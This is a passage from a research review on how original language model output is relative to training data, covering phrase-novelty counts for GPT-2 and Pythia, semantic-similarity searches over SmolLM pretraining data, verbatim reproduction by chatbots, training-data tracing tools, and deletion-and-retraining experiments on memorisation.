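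GPT-2 is much weaker on meaning. It wrote of "a 1,240-lb. (735-kg) device", although 1,240 pounds is about 562 kilograms, and of a 4 ml tank that holds 10.4 ml. Of its 75 new acronyms that appeared beside their full names, only 28% fitted the name, compared with 81% (17 of 21) in the human text. McCoy and colleagues see this as consistent with Bender and colleagues' view that language models learn form and not meaning. Counting new phrases cannot reveal these errors.

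Later models have a related weakness. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions from fiction written by people and by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2. In the models' text, the rarer an expression was in the training data, the less likely the writers were to judge that it fitted its context, and the effect was stronger for the newer, larger OLMo-2. The study found no such link in the human text. Rare wording was also a poor sign of creativity, since the writers judged only about 9% of the most novel expressions creative.

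A few of GPT-2's new words suggest how it forms them. After a passage that mentioned "LHAW", which never occurs in its training data, it wrote "LHAWs". McCoy and colleagues argue that GPT-2 applied a rule here, since it could hardly find words similar to a stem it had never seen. The evidence on GPT-J's word endings pointed towards analogy instead, and GPT-2 seems to use that too. Given the Spanish word "torero", it produced "tearingros" and "tearsros", apparently by replacing "tore" with other forms of "tear", since no English rule adds "-ro" to a verb.

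Assuming that a word is new without checking the training data is risky. Studies of children often treat forms like "becomed" and "teached" as the child's own inventions, but GPT-2's training data contain the wrong regular form of all 92 basic irregular verbs in English.

### Pythia and the Pile

GPT-2's training text takes up about 40 gigabytes, some 3% of the size of the Pile, which is closer to what later models train on. The Pile has 334 billion tokens, too many for the direct search that McCoy and colleagues used, so Merrill and colleagues built an index with a method from genome research. The index represents the whole collection as a network of states. For each token of output, the program follows one link and finds the longest suffix of the output so far that appears in the collection. The search time does not depend on the size of the collection.

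Eight Pythia models, with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, each wrote 500 documents of 1,000 tokens. In the main test, the models had no prompt and sampled from all possible tokens according to their probabilities, instead of only from the most likely ones.

The Pile's validation set, the obvious baseline, contained text from the training data even though its creators had set it aside for testing. Of 500 validation documents, each cut to 1,000 tokens, 2.4% were in the training data in full, 13.6% shared a run of 100 tokens with it, and a quarter shared a run of 50.

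Chance cannot explain matches of that length, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that nine tokens in ten are hard to guess, so that even the best predictor gives the actual token a probability of at most 0.29. A run of n tokens then matches any particular passage with a probability of at most 0.29^(0.9n), and the Pile has about 334 billion places where a passage can start. This gives

P(chance match) ≤ 334,000,000,000 × 0.29^(0.9n)

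The right-hand side falls below 1 at about 24 tokens and is about 0.001 at 30. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying assumption may be strong, but a shared run of 50 tokens is far beyond the limit.

They therefore took a second baseline from Dolma, another public collection, using only Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the creators of the Pile had finished collecting. Against this text, Pythia copied more. In the output of the 12-billion-weight model, 93% of ten-token runs were new, compared with 98% in the human text. For runs of 100 tokens the figures were 99% and 100%. For runs of up to four tokens the order reversed, and Pythia was slightly more novel, with 8% of its two-token runs new against 5%. (The caption of one figure in the paper states this result backwards. The numbers, the text and the abstract agree with each other.)

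Much of the copied material is text that people also copy. One 64-token run that Pythia wrote is the start of the Apache software licence and occurs 45,000 times in the Pile. Another, code that loads standard Linux sound libraries, occurs 213,000 times.

The copied-suffix measure shows how the amount of copying changes with model size and generation method. All lengths are in tokens.

| Text | Mean copied suffix | Longest |
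|---|---|---|
| People, after the Pile | 4.74 | 66 |
| Pythia, 70 million weights | 4.18 | 187 |
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 5.07 | 270 |
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | 6.19 | 376 |
| The same, after 100 tokens of a training document | 7.56 | 976 |
| The same, no prompt, temperature 0.5 | 14.22 | 983 |
| Pile validation set | 29.94 | 1,000 |

Larger models copied more, probably because they can memorise more, although McCoy and colleagues had found no consistent effect of size among the four versions of GPT-2. Prompting with text from a training document raised the mean copy length a little but left the median unchanged, so it mainly lengthened the longest copies.

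How the program picks tokens mattered most. Temperatures below 1 shift probability towards the tokens the model already favours, and at 0 the program always takes the likeliest token. At 0.5, only 71% of Pythia's ten-token runs were new, and at 0 only 69%. Merrill and colleagues found a likely reason by measuring how well the model predicted the last token of a run in the validation text. For runs longer than ten tokens, its prediction error was about half as large when the whole run occurred in the training data. The model therefore gives extra probability to continuing a known phrase, but under free sampling the other tokens still have enough combined probability to interrupt the phrase. Restricting the choice removes many of those alternatives.

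A model's confidence seems a poor test for memorisation. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, gave a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights prompts on four scientific topics. They collected 4,701 runs of six tokens in which the model had given every token a probability of at least 90%. Only 41% of those runs occur in the Pile, though the search missed some matches because its index splits text into tokens differently from Pythia. The share was 67% for text about drugs, where long names recur, and 25% for nuclear physics. About a fifth of the runs repeated part of the prompt, which a model can do confidently without having memorised the text.

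### Why the studies disagree on short phrases

GPT-2 and the Wikipedia models reused short phrases more than people did, while Pythia reused them slightly less. The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect these results.

| | McCoy and colleagues | Merrill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 103 million or 7.7 billion words | 334 billion tokens |
| Unit of counting | Words | Tokens |
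| Prompt in the main test | About 512 words of running text | None |
| Choice of next token | The 40 likeliest | Unrestricted |
| Human baseline | Held-out text from the same collection | Reddit posts and papers written after the Pile |
| New runs of two, model against people | 2–3% against 6% (Wikipedia models) | 8% against 5% |
| New runs of ten, model against people | Over 95%, above people | 93% against 98% |

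Merrill and colleagues suggest that the scale of the models and data may explain the difference. Sampling looks like a better explanation for the short phrases, because changing the sampling in either study reproduces the other's result. McCoy and colleagues' models produced text that was more novel than the human text at every phrase length when they sampled freely. Pythia's short phrases became less novel than the human text when Merrill and colleagues restricted its sampling.

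Measured novelty also depends on whether words or tokens are counted. A token can be a fragment of a word, so an odd name or a misspelling may produce a new pair of tokens where a count of words would find one new word. The size of the collection should matter less for the comparison between model and human text, because a larger collection contains more of the phrases that anyone might write and so lowers the novelty of both.

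The choice of baseline probably matters more for long phrases. The held-out text that McCoy and colleagues used came from the same source as the training text and may have contained near-copies of it, as the Pile's validation set did. Pythia too would look more original than people at every length if it were compared with that validation set. The later baseline has a different weakness, because its posts and papers contain little program code, whereas Pythia writes a good deal of it when given no prompt, and programmers repeat code exactly. Part of the gap between 93% and 98% may therefore come from the kind of text rather than from who wrote it.

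### Few-shot prompts

Neither study used few-shot prompts, which could make a model copy more than it otherwise would, or less.

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Beyond Memorization*. They gave Pythia and OLMo base models five demonstrations each of three tasks: finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry on request, and solving a practical problem with household objects. They then searched the models' training data for runs of four to six tokens from the output. These are the shares of five-token runs that did not appear in the training data, for Pythia's 12-billion-weight model and for the reference answers that come with each dataset.

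| Task | Pythia | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 53% | 52% |
| Line of poetry | 57% | 51% |
| Practical problem | 67% | 75% |

With five examples in the prompt, a base model's wording was about as new as that of the reference answers, but its texts were of lower quality. GPT-4o, which scored the quality of each text from 0 to 1, gave Pythia's stories 0.60 and the reference stories 0.88. It gave Pythia's practical solutions 0.34 and the reference solutions 0.91. The reference stories are not a baseline for human writing, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them.

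When Padmakumar and colleagues replaced the random demonstrations with ones that scored high on a combination of original wording and quality, the share of new runs in the 7-billion-weight OLMo model's poetry rose by 15.5%, and in its practical solutions by 5.5%. Its stories did not change. This fits the idea that demonstrations direct an ability the model already has. The increases could also come from copying the prompt, because the researchers searched only the training data and so counted a phrase copied from the prompt as new if the training data did not contain it. McCoy and colleagues avoided this problem by including the prompt in their search.

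### Models with undisclosed training data

These counts require the complete training data. McCoy and colleagues could study GPT-2 only because OpenAI gave them access to its training text. Outsiders have no access to GPT-3's training data, so they cannot check whether it already contained the sentence about farduddles and the little sister. They also lack access to the training data of today's leading commercial models.

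Researchers can use a large sample of the web as a stand-in for training data. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) collected ten terabytes of web text from before April 2022 and searched it for the output of chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. After subtracting overlap with the prompt, they found that about 7% to 15% of the output, depending on the model, was in passages of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word in the web text. Explanatory writing contained at least three times as much copied text as creative writing.

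At least half of the human texts on comparable tasks had no such run. The human average for film reviews was high because of plagiarism. Of 135 reviews that were at least 80% copied, 101 repeated older reviews from the same site and 21 copied from other sites.

These figures could be too low or too high. The web sample lacks private sources and recent text, so it misses some copies, but many 50-character runs are stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". The best sign that memorisation plays a part comes from news articles. When the chatbots wrote about events from before their training data ended, the overlap was almost twice as high as for later events, though the style was the same.

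### Tracing tools

Newer tools show the matching documents as well as the count. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of an OLMo model's training data. It uses an index that sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the text that follows. For each position in the model's answer, the program finds where the rest of the answer would fall in that index. The longest match is with one of the entries on either side, so a single lookup finds it. The program then discards matches that lie inside longer ones, keeps those made of the rarest tokens, and fetches up to ten documents for each. An answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

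Such a search can show where a phrase may have come from, which a percentage cannot. In one example, OLMo solved a mathematics competition problem, and a line of its calculation appeared word for word in the data for its later training, not its pretraining. In another, a phrase from a Tolkien-style story matched fan fiction about hobbits. Liu and colleagues warn, however, that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output. Testing whether it did requires removing the passage and retraining the model.

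A search for exact matches can miss copied text that has been slightly changed, so finding no match doesn't prove that a passage is new. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) notes that a curly quotation mark or a moved line break is enough to prevent a match, and that an offline index also returns zero matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested *OLMoTrace* on program code in which the researchers had changed the names. *OLMoTrace* did well on passages of seven tokens but fell far behind a rival method on passages of more than 15, because each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share.

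These searches miss paraphrases, so the novelty figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are upper limits on how much of their output was new in more than wording. *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) begins to address this. It uses a language model to generate synonyms and related terms, then looks for documents in which combinations of those terms occur close together. It works on a collection of 4.6 trillion tokens, but Ruckdeschel and colleagues know of only one searchable index of training data on that scale that is open to the public, so outside researchers have few places to use it.

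## Searching the training data for the same meaning in other words

A search for matching phrases cannot detect a paraphrase. Suppose the training data contain the sentence "The old keeper climbed the tower every evening to light the lamp", and a model writes "Each night an elderly man went up the lighthouse stairs and lit its beacon". The sentences share no two consecutive words, and their grammar differs. The n-gram counts and structure tests in RAVEN would not detect any copying, but a reader of both sentences would suspect that the second came from the first.

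Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, call a text novel only if no training passage has a similar meaning, whatever the wording. They searched for such passages in the complete pretraining data of SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models, and tested versions with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights.

### How the search works

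The method relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, and the network's training gives texts with related meanings lists that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures how close they are, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. If φ(y) is the embedding of a model's output y, and the training data are a collection C of passages d, the semantic novelty of y is its distance from the nearest passage:

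novelty(y) = minimum over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

Computing this well for a whole pretraining collection is expensive, so Davydov and colleagues approximate it in three stages.

1. **Retrieval.** They cut the training data into passages of 512 tokens that overlap by 50, and compute an embedding for each. The embeddings and indexes take up about 20 terabytes. For each output, a program finds the 100 passages with the closest embeddings.
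2. **Reranking.** They cut the output into pieces of 50 tokens, then of 100, and so on up to 500, and cut the 100 passages to match. A slower program compares each piece of output with the candidates token by token. The piece's raw score is its similarity to the best match.
3. **Calibration.** They put human-written text through the same stages and divide each raw score for the model by the median human score at that length.

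A calibrated score of 1 means the output is as close to the training data as human text of the same kind. If the human median were 0.60, a piece with a raw score of 0.75 would get 1.25, meaning it is closer to the training data than a typical human piece. The third stage is necessary because even human text from outside the training data gets raw scores well above zero, and those scores vary with length and subject.

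Davydov and colleagues also checked whether 100 candidates were enough. The passage ranked first after reranking usually came from the top 20 of the original list, so a longer list would have changed little. However, they checked this only with 500-token pieces. The program retrieves candidates once for the whole document, so it could still miss the source of a short borrowed passage in a text that is mostly about something else.

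### How closely SmolLM follows its training data

In the first experiment, the models wrote freely, either without a prompt or by continuing the first 1,000 tokens of one of 1,210 Reddit posts and scientific papers. When continuing a document, SmolLM scored about 1 and SmolLM2 slightly higher. Without a prompt, nearly all the models stayed closer to their training data. For the base versions of SmolLM2, the difference from human text was statistically significant at every length tested, up to 500 tokens. Davydov and colleagues conclude that models draw on their training data over much longer stretches than phrase counts had suggested. Merrill and colleagues, for example, had found only 7% of Pythia's ten-token runs in the Pile.

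However, the two findings measure different things. Two 500-token passages can get a high similarity score because both are recipes for lentil soup, even if neither restates the other. The long stretches are therefore stronger evidence that unprompted models write about the usual subjects in the usual way than that they paraphrase particular documents.

Scores in unprompted writing also fell as the texts got longer, which Davydov and colleagues take as a sign that the models generalise to some extent. The same pattern would appear if a model stitched paraphrases together, for example by paraphrasing one passage for 100 tokens and another for the next 100. Each short stretch would have a close match, but no single passage would match the whole.

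The human baseline may also make the models look better than they are, as the Pile's validation set would have done for Pythia. Davydov and colleagues selected their documents by length, not date, from a collection that is not among the SmolLM training sets. But those sets include large web crawls, which could contain some of the same posts and papers.

### Which tasks raise or lower novelty

Nonsense is far from everything in the training data, so it counts as novel. To exclude it, Davydov and colleagues used tasks whose answers can be checked and kept only the correct ones.

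| Task | What the model does | Closeness to training data |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Solves school mathematics problems | Highest, with most scores near 1 |
| OpenRewriteEval | Rewrites a given text | Lower |
| TruthfulQA | Answers questions that invite common misconceptions | Lowest |

They explain the order by how many good answers each task allows. There are few ways to write out a simple calculation but many ways to correct a misconception. Part of the order may also come from each task having its own baseline. The reference texts for rewriting came from a language model, so the researchers used Reddit posts and papers as the baseline for that task instead. A rewritten text also takes its meaning from the text in the prompt, so it will look novel whenever that original is missing from the training data.

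The scores for single answers are noisy. For a problem about how long a car takes to travel 480 miles at half of 60 miles an hour, the base and instruction-tuned versions of the larger SmolLM2 gave almost word-for-word the same solution, halving 60 and dividing 480 by 30. The base model's answer scored 1.31 and the instruction-tuned model's scored 0.73. A measure of meaning should give them similar scores, so only averages over many answers deserve much weight.

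### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a base model to follow requests, made SmolLM2's correct answers less similar to the pretraining data on all three tasks, for both model sizes and at every length. For the older SmolLM, the effect was reliable on TruthfulQA and absent on the mathematics problems. On rewriting, tuning often made the larger SmolLM's correct answers more similar to the pretraining data.

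Davydov and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning teaches models to compose answers in more varied ways, but their examples allow another explanation. When asked how many people are in its family, the tuned SmolLM2 replied that as an AI it has no personal experiences, and the answer scored 0.52. Developers teach chatbots to give that reply after pretraining. The search covered only pretraining text, so an answer the model may have learned nearly by heart counted as novel.

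Another example concerns swallowed gum, which passes through the body according to the reference answer. The base model wrote "Swallowing gum is not harmful", which scored 4.88, almost five times the score of a typical reference answer. The tuned model warned of a blockage in the digestive system and scored 0.51. Both answers passed the check for correctness, although the tuned model's answer, the more novel of the two, is further from the reference.

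One person compared 149 pairs of TruthfulQA answers without knowing which model wrote which. Their choice of the more novel or creative answer matched the scores 83% of the time. This supports the method somewhat, but the tuned model's answers in the published examples are also longer and more detailed, and a reader might prefer them for that reason.

Model size had a less consistent effect. On most tasks, the smaller SmolLM2 models' outputs were further from the training data than those of the larger ones, in line with the finding that bigger Pythia models copy more. SmolLM2 did not follow this pattern in unprompted writing.

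### Ordinary requests to chatbots

The training data of commercial chatbots are secret, so the closest evidence comes from Aerni and colleagues, who in 2024 counted exact matches between chatbots' output and web text. They studied non-adversarial reproduction, their term for a model repeating existing text word for word in response to an ordinary request. Earlier studies had mostly tried to extract memorised text deliberately.

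The researchers wrote or collected 3,696 prompts for 15 kinds of writing, including satire, travel blogs, essays, tutorials and encyclopedia articles. They counted matching passages of at least 50 characters, about nine words, as reproduced, whereas studies of deliberate extraction had usually required 50 tokens, or 150 to 200 characters.

The share of reproduced text was lowest for Google's Gemini 1.5 models and highest for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, but the type of writing mattered more than the model. Encyclopedia articles averaged over 27% reproduced text. Half of the stories written to prompts from a Reddit writing forum had no reproduced run. Among fictional travel posts, half had more than 5% reproduced text. Chatbots from 2023 and 2024 reproduced text at similar rates in about 73,000 real conversations with users.

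The researchers compared the models' output with stories, film reviews and simple explanations that people had posted online after the models' training data ended. The typical human text contained no reproduced text, while the median share in the models' output was as high as 7.5%.

Long copies were rare, with about 2.5% of the models' texts containing a reproduced run of 100 characters and about 0.01% containing one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus repeated 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku repeated 1,024 characters of code for setting up a web server. Six of the longest runs from nine models contained code.

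Telling the models to avoid existing text cut the share they copied from around 16% to around 6% for Meta's Llama 3.1 models, and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. The models could therefore often put the same content in other words when told to, so a low rate of exact copying may hide a good deal of paraphrase, particularly in encyclopedia articles, where the facts come from existing sources. Even with the instruction, some outputs contained copied runs of 600 to 700 characters.

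### Originality and quality

A model can get a perfect novelty score by writing random words. To guard against this in the free-writing experiment, Davydov and colleagues read 50 unprompted texts from each of four SmolLM2 models and discarded the incoherent ones, zero to eight per model. The trends stayed the same.

Padmakumar and colleagues instead built quality into the measure. If o is the share of an output's n-grams that the training data lack, and q is a quality score between 0 and 1, their novelty score is the harmonic mean of the two:

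novelty = 2oq / (o + q)

The combined score is 0 for original gibberish (o = 1, q = 0) and for a perfect poem copied in full (o = 0, q = 1). An output with o = 0.7 and q = 0.6 gets about 0.65. GPT-4o's quality scores correlated moderately with human ratings (0.53 to 0.62 on the three tasks).

Later training also helped on this measure. The table compares the 7-billion-weight OLMo base model, prompted with five demonstrations as before, with its instruction-tuned version.

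| Task | Quality, base | Quality, tuned | New five-token runs, base | New five-token runs, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 0.77 | 0.85 | 37.4% | 42.2% |
| Line of poetry | 0.39 | 0.62 | 41.3% | 70.5% |
| Practical problem | 0.46 | 0.62 | 52.0% | 55.9% |

These results are stronger evidence than SmolLM's that tuning increases originality. Padmakumar and colleagues also searched the tuning data, so a reply the model had learned in tuning would not have counted as new, at least if the model repeated it exactly. Another group had found that tuning made models less original. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the findings differ because that group compared the models' output with a large general collection of web text.

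Other ways of raising originality mostly lowered quality. As the base model's temperature was raised, the share of new phrases increased steadily, but the novelty score rose at first and then fell as the text deteriorated. The researchers also had the tuned model answer a prompt, listed the ideas it had used, and told it to avoid them in the next attempt. After three rounds, the share of new six-token runs in its stories rose from 68% to 73%, but quality dropped from 0.85 to 0.74. On practical problems, quality dropped from 0.62 to 0.56 and the wording became no more original.

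The revised version of this work, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, adds newer models and softens two conclusions. The first version found that models in general wrote less novel text than humans do on the internet, but the revision finds this only for some base models. The revision also finds that prompting, including carefully chosen demonstrations, has a much smaller effect than model size or later training. The gains the first version found from original demonstrations therefore give modest support to the idea that demonstrations direct what a base model writes.

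Expert readers can check both halves of the score. In a small additional test, Saakyan and colleagues found that leading commercial models produced creative expressions less often than people did. On a separate set of texts, novelty ratings from a language model matched the preferences of expert writers better than an n-gram measure did.

### What a match or a failed search proves

A close match in meaning does not prove that a model derived its output from the matching passage, because the facts and the task can lead independent writers to similar answers. Anyone who knows that gum is harmless would write something like the base SmolLM2's answer, and a pupil who has never seen the car problem would divide 480 by 30. The calibration step allows for such matches on average, since they occur in human writing too, but it cannot show which individual answers came from a remembered passage.

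The news articles in Aerni and colleagues' study give a better idea of how much overlap is accidental. Even for events too recent for the chatbots to have memorised any report, the overlap was a little over half as high as for earlier events.

A search that finds no match proves equally little. A matching passage may be in data that the researchers did not search, as with the reply about being an AI. The output may also combine several passages, none of which resembles it as a whole.

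The search can also miss paraphrases, and nobody has measured how often this one does. Davydov and colleagues tested the retrieval stage on 9,518 documents by taking a sentence from the middle of each, dividing the document into chunks, and ranking the chunks by similarity to the sentence. The right chunk typically ranked first, though it fell by about one place on average when the sentence was at the end of its chunk. That test is much easier than the real task, because the chunk contained the sentence word for word and only had to outrank a few others from the same document. A harder test would insert known paraphrases into the full collection and count how many the program finds.

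Mathematical methods can estimate, without retraining the model, whether a passage caused an output. But they need so much computation that Davydov and colleagues know of only one study that has applied them to a whole pretraining collection.

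## Deleting passages from the training data and training again

Ablation means deleting a passage from the training data and training a new model from scratch on the rest. It can show whether the original model needed the passage to produce its answer, which a search of the training data cannot. If the new model answers the same prompt in the same way, the original did not need the passage.

Training again from scratch takes a lot of computing. Even a model with 1.6 billion weights takes about eight days to train on one Nvidia H100 chip, and a thorough experiment needs many such models. Training an existing model further on other text takes less computing but removes little of what it has memorised. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares a model named Comma with DFM Decoder, which is Comma trained on another 30 billion tokens, a third of them from the original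 collection. Given the openings of documents from that collection, Comma copied at least 50 consecutive tokens from the collection in 13.6% of its outputs, and DFM Decoder did so in 11.4%.

### What a model still completes after deletion

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025; not the team behind *OLMoTrace*) trained four models of the GPT-2 design, with 304 million to 2.8 billion weights, each on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document, always took the most likely next token, and recorded the cases where the model reproduced the following 25 tokens exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 sequences.

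The researchers deleted these memorised sequences from the training data, using filters of different strictness. The exact filter removed a 50-token passage only if every token matched a memorised sequence. The other three removed any 50-token passage that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens, respectively, with a memorised sequence. The researchers then trained a new model from scratch on each filtered dataset. The table shows the share of the memorised sequences that each new model still completed word for word.

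| Model size (weights) | Exact filter | 20-token filter | 10-token filter | 5-token filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 million | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 774 million | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

Deleting every exact copy left at least 40% of the completions in place. Under the 5-token filter only about 1% survived, though for the 1.6-billion-weight model that still meant 1,652 sequences. This filter also deletes ordinary text, because the 150,000 sequences contain many common five-token phrases. It removed 31% of the training text, so the general loss of data may explain part of the drop.

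The researchers repeated the test with 100-token sequences, putting 50 of the tokens in the prompt. The 1.6-billion-weight model completed 43% of the sequences after exact deletion and 0.8% under the 10-token filter. If a 25-token completion counts as a match when it differs from the original by up to ten tokens, the share that survives exact deletion rises from 40% to 61%.

To see how much was due to chance, Liu and colleagues trained the 1.6-billion-weight model five times on the data left by the exact filter. Each model completed between 39.6% and 43.6% of the memorised sequences, but which ones it completed varied. The second model completed about 82% of the sequences that the first had completed, and only 23% of the memorised sequences were completed by all five models. Two models trained on identical data can therefore differ on a given sequence, so a new model's failure to complete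 one does not prove that the old model relied on the deleted passage.

### Which survivors are leftover copies

The surviving sequences are of several kinds, and the mix changes with the filter. These examples come from samples that the paper prints.

| Surviving text | Filter it survived | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution | Exact | Copies with small differences remained |
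| A web page on the history of the surname McSweeney | Exact | A memorised template, with the name copied from the prompt |
| "History crime and punishment", over and over | 5 tokens | Repetition of the prompt |
| Exam question numbers, Q1 (d) onwards | 5 tokens | Continuing a count |
| The ten times table, from 10 × 3 | 5 tokens | Continuing a count |
| The alphabet, or US state abbreviations in order | 5 tokens | An order known from other pages |
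| US presidents with their dates in office | 5 tokens | Facts known from other pages |

Most survivors of the exact filter look like leftover copies. Liu and colleagues picked six survivors at random, two each from the exact, 20-token and 10-token filters, and for all six they found passages in the training data that differed by fewer than 20 tokens. One near-copy of the Sixth Amendment leaves out "speedy and public", and another lacks a comma. An advertisement for an essay-writing service appears in the data with many different essay titles. A model that completes these texts is still reproducing memorised text, and at most copies a name from the prompt.

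After the 5-token filter, the new model still continued an alphabet written with dashes, although the filter should have removed every passage containing a run such as "G - H - I". It also continued the list of presidents, although no passage giving Thomas Jefferson's name and dates in the list's format should have remained. The model must have learned the order of the letters, and the order and dates of the presidents, from pages that set them out differently, and fitted them to the format in the prompt. This is a small generalisation, because the model memorised the facts and only had to adapt the layout. Repeated phrases and counting need even less from the training data, since the prompt already shows the pattern.

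Three checks support this reading. As the filter became stricter, three groups each made up a larger share of the sequences the retrained model could still complete: those that OpenAI's GPT-2 could also complete, those that a model trained on different web text could also complete, and those that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro classified as simple patterns.

Liu and colleagues report finding no "creative generalization" among the survivors. Their method could hardly have found any, because they tested only text that the first model had already reproduced exactly, and a new model passed only if it chose the same 25 tokens. A sensible continuation with different wording counted as a failure. The experiment shows that generalisation explains some exact matches, but it cannot show how much of a model's original writing depends on generalisation.

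### A replication with more training text

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the deletion with only the exact filter. They retrained the open model OLMo-2-1B, which despite its name has 1.5 billion weights, on 210 billion tokens, and ran ten experiments in the same training run to save money. For the deletion experiment, they chose 1,000 sequences that an ordinary version of the model had memorised, again with 25 tokens in the prompt and 25 to complete, and replaced the training text around every exact copy. This changed 1.1 billion tokens, which suggests that many of the sequences were repeated very often.

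The new model completed 74.4% of the sequences, although it had never seen any of them word for word. The paper's supplement gives the figure only as "above 60%". The choice of text probably explains part of the gap with Liu and colleagues' 40%. Many of the memorised sequences were software licences and other boilerplate, such as an Apache licence notice that begins "Copyright 2013". Deleting that notice leaves similar ones with other years or names. A collection more than six times as large would also contain more near-copies.

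Other experiments in the same run could have affected the result. Bordt and Pawelczyk searched the text added for those experiments to make sure it did not put the deleted sequences back. They also had a general test for interference between experiments, but they say it does not suit this experiment. The replication supports the finding that exact deletion often fails, but it used no stricter filter, so it cannot help distinguish the effect of leftover copies from that of patterns.

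### Learning a text from damaged copies

Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse, teaching models a text without ever showing them an intact copy. They gave a little more training to already pretrained Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 models, which had between 500 million and 9 billion weights. The three main targets were a newspaper report on the sprinter Noah Lyles, a social media post about tokens and a Google blog post about a quantum chip. Each was about 250 tokens long and too recent to have been in Gemma-2's training data. They made 2,000 damaged copies of each target and trained the models on those. They counted a completion as successful if it was more than 90% similar to the original.

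Three kinds of damage gave different results.

- **Chunks.** Each copy contained one piece of the target surrounded by random tokens. With pieces of 25 tokens the models mostly failed, and with pieces of 100 only some succeeded.
- **Missing tokens.** Random tokens replaced some of the real ones, in different places in each copy. Even the smallest model reproduced the target when half of the tokens were random.
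- **Changed capitals.** Random letters switched between upper and lower case, which changes the tokens but not the words. This generally worked, although the output could have odd capitals too.

Larger models usually did better. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues report in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Weren't Explicitly Trained On*, a poster on the same work, that about ten weight updates were needed. At 32 copies per update, that is about 320 damaged copies.

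Missing tokens probably worked so well because the random tokens differ from copy to copy while the real ones recur in the same places. Over many copies the model learns to predict the real token at each position, even though no single copy has them all. The models had also learned English in pretraining, which may have helped. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found signs that a passage's overlap with the pretraining data affects how a Pythia model learns the passage in later training.

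Whether the copies shared any phrase with the target depends on the length of phrase. If half of the tokens are replaced at random, a given run of ten tokens stays whole in about one copy in 1,024:

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

A set of 2,000 copies would therefore contain most ten-token runs of the target once or twice, but almost no runs of 20. Replacing every second token instead ensures that no copy keeps two neighbouring tokens. The experiment's conclusion holds in both cases, because a search for long exact matches would find nothing.

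These results also affect tests for contamination. For GPT-4, OpenAI looked for benchmark text that shared a 50-character string with the training data, and for Llama 3, Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens. A developer could evade such checks by altering the benchmark questions, and the checks might also miss near-copies that nobody altered on purpose.

An exact match is therefore an unreliable sign of memorisation. A model can complete a training passage word for word because the passage follows a pattern, so some of the long matches found by counting copied phrases may not be memorised. New wording does not prove understanding either, because a model can learn a passage from altered copies.

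### Whether memorising affects general ability

Deletion changes what a model can memorise. *Memory Dial* changes how strongly training pushes it to memorise. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, combined the loss, the usual measure of prediction error in pretraining, with a second loss computed at a temperature of 0.1, which pushes the model harder towards certainty about the training text:

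loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

At α = 0 training is normal, and at α = 1 it uses only the sharpened loss. They trained six models, with 82 million to 27 billion weights, at six values of α. For each of five benchmarks, they repeated 50 questions and their answers many times in the training text and left out 950 others.

Accuracy on the 50 questions rose with α for every model and benchmark. From α = 0 to α = 1, it rose by an average of about 10 percentage points for the smallest model and 21 for the largest. Accuracy on the other questions hardly changed, with no difference larger than 0.7 points. So in this setting, a model could memorise much more without getting better or worse at questions it had not seen. However, ten continuations of the same prompt became more alike. Their average overlap rose from 0.37 at α = 0 to 0.53 at α = 1, on a scale where 1 means they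 use the same set of tokens.

Each run had only 449 updates, however, and the two largest models started from versions that other developers had already trained, so general ability had little time to change in either direction. Every setting of α encourages memorising beyond what ordinary training already causes, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a model memorises less. Two tables also report different accuracies on unseen questions at α = 0, 63.2% and 45.8%, for the same small model on what appears to be the same benchmark. Zhang and Emami take a shrinking gap between the model's prediction error on seen and unseen text as a sign of memorisation, but memorising the seen text should widen that gap.

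*Position* (2026), a review of research on training, concludes that a model usually needs to see a passage many times before it can recite it. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, tested this by repeating excerpts from old books in the training text of small models. In models trained to fill gaps in a text, word-for-word recall rose roughly in proportion to the number of repetitions.

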